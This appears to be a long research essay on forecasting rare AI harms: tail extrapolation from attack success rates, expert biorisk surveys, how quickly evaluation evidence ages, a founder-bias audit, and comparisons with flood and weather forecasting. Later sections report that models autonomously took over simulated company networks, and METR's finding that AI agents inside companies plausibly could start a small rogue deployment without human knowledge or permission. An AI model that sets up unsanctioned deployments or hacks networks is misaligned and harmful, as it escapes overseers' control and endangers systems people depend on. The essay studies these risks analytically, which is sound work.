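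A 50-fold average error is still large, but it comes partly from a minority of very bad forecasts. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They also did well on multiple-choice questions in which a model, given various job descriptions, chose between a harmless action and a power-seeking or similarly misaligned one. They predicted the highest probability of the misaligned choice to within five percentage points on average.

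Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence because that took little computation, but a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways. Angell and colleagues found a way to measure harmful answers of any wording with less computation. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. This method, called importance sampling, can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict accurately how bad the worst cases would be among the other 70%. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length.

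*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event using only the model's answers. The method breaks the event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an answer that hardly stops, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an answer that hardly stops. At each stage, the researchers search near the prompts that came closest to the rare event. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate the chance of extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially between models, and also varied with the set of prompts used on the same model. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using them to compare models under fixed conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

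All of these methods extrapolate from a few uses of a model to many uses of the same model. Jones and colleagues used a and b to describe how the tested model responds to one kind of query. They assumed that test queries and real queries came from the same source, but acknowledged that attackers may change their approach. They didn't try to predict a and b for a later model.

Once a successor exists, its developer can estimate both numbers again from about a thousand queries. Before then, a forecaster has to guess how the line will move, and a modest error in that guess greatly changes the forecast for the rarest queries. In the invented example, suppose the successor's worst query in 1,000 still succeeds once in 10,000 tries, but the exponent shrinks by half at each step instead of by a third. Its worst query in 100,000 then succeeds once in ten tries instead of once in 60.

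### Floods in a changing climate

Engineers who design dams and flood walls also have to estimate events larger than any on record. They collect the highest water level of each year, fit a curve and read off, for example, the level that a river is expected to exceed once in 100 years. This works if the river's floods keep following the same curve. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) use "stationarity" for the assumption that natural systems vary within limits that don't change. They argue that, because of climate change, water planners should no longer assume this by default. According to a US government climate laboratory's summary of the paper, the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure planned on this assumption.

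The same arithmetic applies to floods as to AI-assisted attacks. If yearly peak water levels followed a normal curve and their average rose by half a standard deviation, what used to be the 100-year flood would come about once in 30 years. A town could see only slightly higher water in most years and still have a flood wall that was far too low.

Jones and colleagues' method is like using ten years of records to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years of the same climate, and replacing the model is like changing the climate. A hydrologist gets only one yearly peak each year and may need decades to notice that the curve has moved, but an AI developer can send a new model thousands of prompts in a day and measure its curve directly. This helps only with what the model writes or does in tests. Nobody can speed up the record of actual AI-assisted epidemics or attacks on power grids, and developers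 replace their models long before such a record could build up.

### What experts expect

When there is no record of past disasters, forecasters can ask people for their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, first with no assumption about AI and then supposing that AI had gained certain abilities. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post, adds the superforecasters' figures and the scenario both groups considered most dangerous.

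| Assumption about AI | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| It matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| It helps 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, and also helps with attack plans and obtaining DNA | 2.3% | 3% |

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched them in April 2025. By the median expert's own reasoning, the chance of an epidemic in 2028 was therefore 1.5%, not 0.3%. Misjudging the date of this advance by five years or more had led to a fivefold underestimate of the risk.

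An expert who learns that AI passed the test years early may instead decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it had seemed. Later evidence gives this view some support. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory study with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those who had only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

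Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, and in a separate survey they overestimated how much it would help a novice with lab work. These errors push a risk estimate in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

After seeing the laboratory results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had originally disagreed by far more than that, with a quarter of them putting the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. Their forecasts implied that the median would rise to 0.7% if a later study found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

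The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers a wider range of harms. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

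The panel also gave separate forecasts for two possible futures. In one, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |
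| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the experts' estimates, the pace of AI progress makes a moderate difference to the everyday harm and a large one to the extreme harm, as expected from the arithmetic of tails. These estimates are opinions and can't confirm the arithmetic, but they show how heavily an expert's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on a forecast of capability. Such forecasts have often been wrong even a year ahead.

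### The reference class objection

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Car insurers do this by looking at accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something will happen. Extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but they can't infer from either whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has one correct reference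 class, and that the problem is a matter of degree.

Another way to estimate a rare risk is to calculate its probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. They can then extrapolate to an impact nobody has seen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

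The remaining option is personal judgement, but a forecaster's good record on other questions proves little about their forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet a common scoring rule would need about 100 million forecasts to reliably show that the other forecaster was better, and another common rule would need about a trillion. Underestimates are easier to catch, because under one of these rules a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to choose a higher number.

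Judgements also differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The objection is strongest for extinction and weaker for smaller disasters. Epidemics, laboratory accidents and terrorist attacks have all happened, so forecasters have some past cases to start from, even if AI changes how often they occur. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate a yearly risk from a test result. It supposes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also enables them to plan an attack. The yearly chance that a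 lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Critics can dispute each step of such a calculation, which they can't do with a bare opinion.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address the risk with policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development. One reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and someone who cares more about preventing disasters could reasonably reject it.

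Deciding whether to fund a safeguard implies a judgement about the size of the risk, even if no one writes down an estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion in damage. On expected costs alone, it is worth buying if the chance without it is above 0.2%, so a government that declines acts as though the chance is lower. The government only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.2%. But the middle half of the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' first survey, who were judging outbreaks of roughly this size, gave estimates ranging from 0.005% to 1%, so they would have disagreed even about that.

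## How fast evidence about a model goes out of date

The laboratory study that led 26 forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 used models from mid-2025. An attacker in 2028 could use models about three years newer. The evidence age of a test result is the time between the release of the tested model and when someone uses the result. It starts increasing before testing begins and continues to increase for as long as people rely on the result.

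### Three clocks

Calendar age is one way to measure how much has changed since a model was tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) adds two others: the number and size of successor releases, and changes to the tools and settings around the model. All three are measured from the tested model's release, but they increase at different rates.

The release dates in Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) show that the time between model releases varies widely. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after Gemini 3.7 Flash, while Mistral took more than a year to release the successor to one of its large models. A 200-day-old test result could therefore come from a model several generations behind or from the newest model in its line.

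Tools and settings can change without a new model. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights. Requests that triggered its safeguards could also go to Opus 4.8, so some people who asked for Fable 5 got answers from a different model. Changes of this kind can matter more than a new release. A better scaffold let GPT-4 Turbo exploit far more memory flaws, and nobody could have predicted that by counting days or releases.

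A hospital that still runs the tested model with the same settings can keep using an old test result. Someone forecasting what attackers will be able to do has to track all three rates of change, because attackers can choose the newest model and the best tools.

### How old published evidence is

Iacono measured how old the newest model in each of 40 studies was when the study was published. The studies came out between July 2025 and July 2026 and covered subjects including medicine, education, coding and social behaviour. The median age was 281 days. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The remaining study was a laboratory report.

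Papers published quickly could still contain old evidence. One appeared three days after its journal accepted it, but the newest model tested in it was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on a single day in July 2026 included no tests of models released in the previous 455 days.

In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a newer public version at publication. Only three studies had clearly rerun some of their tests on a successor. Only seven specified precisely which version they tested, so readers of the others often could not tell which model the results came from, let alone whether they still held for the next one.

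These proportions apply only to the 40 studies, which Iacono chose for variety rather than at random. Iacono was the only person who coded them, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and nobody independently checked the coding. All 40 studies included an OpenAI model. The ages are low estimates in one respect, because Iacono counted from the newest model in each study even if most of the analysis used older ones.

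Two much larger reviews found a similar lag. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 medical publications and could calculate the age of the models tested for about half of them. The average age rose from four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026, because researchers moved to newer models too slowly to stop it from rising. If they had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, it would have reached almost 33 months.

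Randomised trials, the most rigorous medical studies, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. The gap arose mainly because 62% of trials tested model families that developers had stopped updating, against 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials of families still receiving new versions were no further behind than other studies. But only 22 trials tested such a family, so the slowness of trials may still explain part of the gap. Researchers could remove much of the gap by choosing newer models at the start.

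*Frontier Lag* measured the lag in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of in days. Its sample of 18,574 papers covered law, education, coding and science as well as medicine. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, or about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Delay does not explain all of it, because researchers often tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available.

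The size of that gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers that the researchers could read in full gave a test date. For the rest, the researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. No one reran the old tests to find out which conclusions would change, so a large gap does not show that a paper's conclusions are wrong.

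### What 281 days is worth

METR's doubling times also give a rough way to convert evidence age into growth. With an evidence age of A days in place of the lead time, and a doubling time of d days, the trend formula gives a growth factor of:

2^(A/d)

| Age of the newest model at publication | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 56 days (median preprint) | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
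| 281 days (median of all 40 studies) | 6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 395 days (median journal article) | 12-fold | 3.6-fold |

281 days is about 2.6 doublings at the faster pace and about 1.3 at the slower one. So by the time the median study appeared, the best new models could handle software tasks between 2.5 and six times as long as the best models could when the tested model was released. If a policymaker reads that study a year after publication, another year of growth raises the factor to about 60 at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

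These factors apply only to the kinds of software and research-engineering tasks that METR timed. Many of the 40 studies tested other things, and a model with a time horizon six times as long isn't six times as good at diagnosing illness or teaching children. Even in software, a test score may barely move when the time horizon doubles if the older model already solved nearly every problem. The calculation also assumes that the tested model was among the best when it came out, but a cheaper model would already have been behind the best ones.

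### Why no single half-life exists

A half-life is the time in which half of something disappears. It works for radioactive atoms because an atom's chance of decaying in the next hour is the same however long it has existed. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, use the same mathematics to illustrate how evidence loses its value. They start with the confidence that the available evidence justifies a decision, such as keeping an AI system in use. Without new evidence, that confidence falls:

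Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Here Conf₀ is the confidence at the starting time t₀, and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life is ln 2 / λ. If the decision requires a confidence of at least τ, the evidence is good enough until:

t − t₀ = ln(Conf₀/τ) / λ

Suppose a company starts out 95% confident and requires at least 80% confidence. If the evidence has a half-life of one year, it is sufficient for only three months, and with a half-life of five years, it is sufficient for about 15 months. Evidence can become too weak for a decision long before its half-life has passed, and a stricter requirement shortens the time further.

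Srivastava and Sah did not derive this curve from data. They say that real decay is often sudden and doesn't always go in one direction, and that a more faithful model would let λ vary as circumstances change. Another flaw is that the formula eventually takes confidence to zero. Their own argument implies that confidence should fall only to the level someone would have without the evidence. For example, a person who has seen no test results may still have good reasons to doubt that a small, old model could attack a power grid.

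Test results go out of date unevenly from one release to the next. Tests of GPT-5.5 were still a good guide to OpenAI's best model when Sol arrived, since the two did about equally well in Irregular's tests. Astra followed eight weeks later. Time horizons would have grown by only about 40% in that time at METR's faster pace, yet Astra could reliably take over Zero Energy, which Sol had never done. Assuming steady progress would have overstated how much the evidence aged when Sol was released and greatly understated it when Astra was.

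How long a safety finding lasts also depends on how close the tested model was to the danger threshold. A company might worry about any model with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. If the best model's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a finding that it is below that threshold lasts almost 11 months when the time horizon starts at two hours, but about six weeks when it starts at 12 hours.

How long a claim stays true also depends on its wording. "Language models score 68%" may be false by the time it is published, whereas "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024", an example adapted from Iacono, will remain true. *Frontier Lag* estimates that about half of the abstracts in its sample draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

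Iacono expects that claims about what current systems can do, and which is best, will quickly go out of date. On the software test SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, though under somewhat different conditions. Models may keep failing in the same ways even when their scores rise. Findings about trust, learning or how an organisation adopts AI often last longer still, unless they depend on something the model could not yet do. This ordering is plausible, but nobody has tested whether it predicts which conclusions will fail.

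### A bias that lasted longer than its measurements

Facchini tracked one finding across several changes of model. In the experiment, Facchini asked language models to act as investors. Each model read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin, and university, which was either famous, such as Harvard or Oxford, or much less famous. Facchini ran the experiment in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 requests to models from five companies.

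Models gave founders from famous universities more money on average in all 16 runs. Each run was one model answering 5,400 requests about the same pitch on one occasion. The bias persisted over 13 months, although by the end two of the four models from 2025 had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and version date. When Facchini sent it the same prompts a year later, the average advantage of a famous university had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000. In 2025 the model had also given more money to founders with French names than to those with white American names, and in 2026 that difference was gone.

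The evidence for a change in GPT-4.1 is good but not conclusive. A joint test of all nine measured effects found a difference between the two years that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. When Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks later, the results had not detectably changed, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the earlier difference. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model, or it may have served a different model under the same name. It's impossible to tell which from the answers alone, and the 2025 records don't include the server's label for the model that replied.

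The replacements had the same bias in different forms. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from famous universities seven percentage points more often than others, and gave them about €30,000 more when it did invest. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who relied on the old results would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts, but most of it was now in the decision to invest. Claude Fable 5.1's bias grew by almost a quarter in five weeks, even though its name stayed the same.

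So the 2025 audit was a good guide to the direction of the bias in 2026, but not to its size or form. Facchini attributes the bias to the models' similar training data, in which investors have usually rewarded a prestigious education. If that is right, the bias should last until developers change the data or deliberately train it away. But Facchini chose this bias partly because it was large and appeared in every model, so it was more likely than most to persist. Facchini also developed this explanation after seeing the results from the first two dates.

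Buyers often can't tell when a measurement has gone out of date. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found that AI companies promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and that in the two cases where a promise could be checked, the company gave three months instead of six. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect a model's answers. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in its changelog, so a customer who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the announcement.

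### Simulated networks

Findings about hacking ability went out of date much faster. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes tests on two simulated networks. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview could not complete the other network, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants.

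The table adds the later results for these networks and for Zero Energy, which AISI built after April.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
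| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

The finding that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network was still sound in December, but the finding that it could not complete Cooling Tower was out of date after about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's report that the version that completed Cooling Tower was a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the model. Because Anthropic kept the name Mythos Preview, a reader who knew only the name would have missed the change.

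Mythos's failure on Cooling Tower was weak evidence from the start. AISI said in April that the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so the test did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI also found that performance on its networks was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

The tests went out of date along with the results. In April, AISI warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. By May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment and departed so far from earlier trends that it was uncertain whether reliable forecasts were still possible. Zero Energy was again somewhat difficult, but only for models up to Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports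 that GPT-6 Astra failed to complete all twelve runs only because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one. The success rate on Zero Energy therefore can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is any better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from this table, because the networks differ and the models come from two companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. In April, AISI had written that it could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy is evidence that newer models can get past stronger security controls, but not that they can defeat people actively defending a network.

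Developers' goals may help explain why findings about hacking went out of date in weeks while the bias lasted more than a year. AI companies compete to make their models better at coding and long tasks, and hacking draws on the same skills. They have less reason to work on how a founder's university affects a model's output. If this is right, a finding that a model lacks an ability will usually go out of date sooner when developers are trying to improve that ability or a closely related one.

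### An assessment with dates in its title

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually clear about the age of its evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission.

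METR concluded that between February 16 and March 16 such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one highly robust, for instance against a company that made shutting it down a high priority. METR published this on May 19, when the evidence was two to three months old, and expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months".

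The two parts of this conclusion go out of date at different rates. If agents could start a small rogue deployment in March, their successors probably can too, unless companies have improved their safeguards or trained the motive away. METR expected the other finding, that agents could not make such a deployment robust, to weaken. At METR's faster pace, time horizons would have grown about fivefold by early December, almost nine months after the assessment period ended. But that figure is a poor guide to how much the finding has weakened. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents did best on work whose results are easy to check, and significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement or an understanding of opponents. A robust rogue deployment would depend heavily on those weaker abilities, and the doubling time doesn't measure how fast they are improving.

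METR designed the assessment to be repeated and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The assessment covers each company's internal use of AI and isn't tied to the release of a particular model, so it can include models that the public has not seen. The companies could redact private information or withdraw without public notice, and METR acknowledges that this pilot could not provide strong accountability.

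## What the comparison with weather forecasting shows

METR could put dates on its assessment, but it could not calculate how long the findings would hold. Meteorologists come much closer. They know how accurate a forecast for three, seven or ten days ahead usually is, and they have a theory of why forecasts eventually stop being accurate. AI forecasts also get worse with lead time, but they may not follow the same pattern, with good accuracy for the next few months and none beyond some fixed limit.

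### How a small error grows

A weather forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, including its temperature, pressure and winds. A computer model calculates the state a short time later, then repeats the calculation from that result. The first estimate is always slightly wrong, because instruments can't measure the air everywhere. The atmosphere is also chaotic, meaning two almost identical states gradually become very different.

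The error can't grow for ever. At its maximum, the forecast is no closer to the real weather than the weather of a random day at the same time of year would be. If the starting error is e, the maximum is E and the error doubles every d days, the error reaches its maximum after:

T = d × log₂(E/e)

Suppose errors double every two days. A starting error of 1/64 of the maximum doubles six times and reaches the maximum in 12 days. Each halving of the starting error adds two days. Progress gets harder, but under this formula a forecaster with good enough instruments could still see months ahead.

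The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real limit is stricter. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that no observer can distinguish some systems with exact laws from systems that depend on chance. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to storms that cover half a continent, and errors double faster in the smaller ones. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that if those errors also spread to larger motions, the range of prediction is finite. Researchers widely accept this theory, though many object to the equations Lorenz used, which describe flow in only two dimensions.

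A made-up example shows why better instruments help less and less. Suppose an error takes 7 days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, 3.5 days to spread from the next size down to the medium-sized ones, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller size. The total never exceeds 14 days, however many sizes we count. If each improvement in the instruments lets them measure one size smaller, the first extends the forecast by 3.5 days and the tenth by about ten minutes.

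### The two-week limit

The two-week estimate is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to work by Charney and others in 1966, in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz (1975) gave a doubling time of about four days for very simple models.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues made a more recent estimate in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They used much more detailed models, and in one experiment they ran the same model from almost identical starting states to see how long the runs stayed similar. According to Penn State, where Zhang worked, they put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks on average. Reliable forecasts for the middle latitudes already reached nine or ten days, which left room to extend them by four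 or five days.

In Vonich and Hakim's summary of the 2019 result, forecasters would have to cut the starting error to a tenth of its current size to extend skill to about 15 days. If Lorenz was right, the next tenfold cut would extend it by even less. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. At that pace, gaining the remaining days would take four or five decades.

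### A longer limit, found in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. They worked with GraphCast, a neural network trained on records of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over six hours. Most traditional weather models instead solve equations for the motion of the air.

Vonich and Hakim ran forecasts from the standard estimates of the atmosphere's state at midnight and noon on every day of 2020, and compared them with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly made slight changes to each starting state to reduce the error. The changes were about as large as the errors such estimates normally contain. The adjustments reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in all 732 cases. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, with starting states adjusted to fit the following 32 days, useful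 skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill remained at 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, and they infer that small-scale errors may disturb large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had also suggested that errors in the large patterns, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts.

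Another explanation is that the adjusted starting states partly cancelled GraphCast's own mistakes. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Four days into the forecast, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the difference. Vonich and Hakim accept that the rest comes partly from corrections that suit GraphCast in particular.

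AI weather models also lack the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the real atmosphere may lack it too. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give a strong reason to doubt this. They trained AI models on a simple artificial system with known equations, slow large-scale variables and fast small-scale ones. Tiny errors grow fast in this system. In an AI model trained only on the large-scale variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew about eight times too slowly. That model still forecast the large scales much better than one trained on complete data.

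Tests showed a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. Forecasts from the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days. Errors in the hourly version grew more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. A model can therefore forecast well and still be a poor guide to how predictable the atmosphere is.

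### Errors about the state and errors about the laws

A forecast can go wrong because the starting state was wrong or because the model's laws were wrong. The two-week limit concerns only the first kind of error. After critics of the 2019 study raised the problem of faulty models, *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (Sun, 2020) argued that model error does not affect the atmosphere's own limit. Working forecasters have to deal with both kinds of error, which the GraphCast experiment showed are hard to separate.

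In a forecast about AI, the starting state is what today's best models can do, including abilities that testers have missed. The laws describe how computing power, data and research affect the abilities of the next model. Nobody knows these laws in any detail, so most forecasters use a trend line fitted to past models instead.

AI forecasts fail in a different way from weather forecasts. Meteorologists know the laws governing the atmosphere well but measure its current state imperfectly, and that initial error grows until it ruins the forecast. Halving the initial error therefore improves the later part of the forecast. When forecasters extrapolate a trend in AI capabilities, the error that grows with lead time is the error in the trend's estimated slope, so better tests of current models mainly improve short-range forecasts.

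AI would become more like the weather in this respect if it sped up its own development. If today's model were slightly better at research than its testers believed, the next one would arrive sooner than forecast and speed up research further. The forecast error would grow with each generation and could be large after two years.

### Forecasts with a range of outcomes

Since the starting state is uncertain, weather services run their models many times from slightly different starting states, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs produce a storm, the forecaster can put its chance at about 30%. The average of the runs is also more accurate than a single run because random errors partly cancel. Vonich and Hakim cite work in which averaging extended forecast skill to about 23 days.

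An ensemble can still produce too narrow a range of forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one of the world's leading physics-based models. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records set on land in 2022 were hotter than every run had predicted, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. Some misses are inevitable when researchers look only at days that turned out to be extreme. But when Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, which learns from an ensemble's past errors, the share fell to between 9% and 16%.

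AI forecasters can build a similar ensemble by varying today's capability, the doubling time and the starting date of the trend. But every run still uses a smooth curve, so the runs may all be wrong together. AI forecasters also can't make the correction that helped the weather ensemble, because there are too few past AI forecasts to show how much to widen the range.

### Storms stronger than any in the data

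The AI harms that matter most have never happened. Meteorologists face a similar problem with "gray swans", weather events that are physically possible but stronger than any on record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could learn about such storms from weaker ones.

Researchers trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, but left out nearly all tropical storms in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step hurricane scale. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from later years, and it consistently underpredicted their strength. For Hurricane Lee, which strengthened very quickly in 2023, all its forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, and none reached Category 5. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full data did reach Category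 5, though about a day late.

Removing the strong hurricanes had also removed a quarter of the training data. To check whether the smaller dataset was the cause, Sun and colleagues trained other models with the same amount of data removed at random but all the strong hurricanes left in. Those models did about as well as models trained on the full data. The training data without strong hurricanes still included storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressure, but these didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from a different process.

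The model did better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, then tested the model on Category 5 storms in that ocean. It predicted that all of these storms would strengthen, and many of its forecasts reached Category 5. It was usually less accurate than a model trained on the full data, but far more accurate than one trained without any strong storms.

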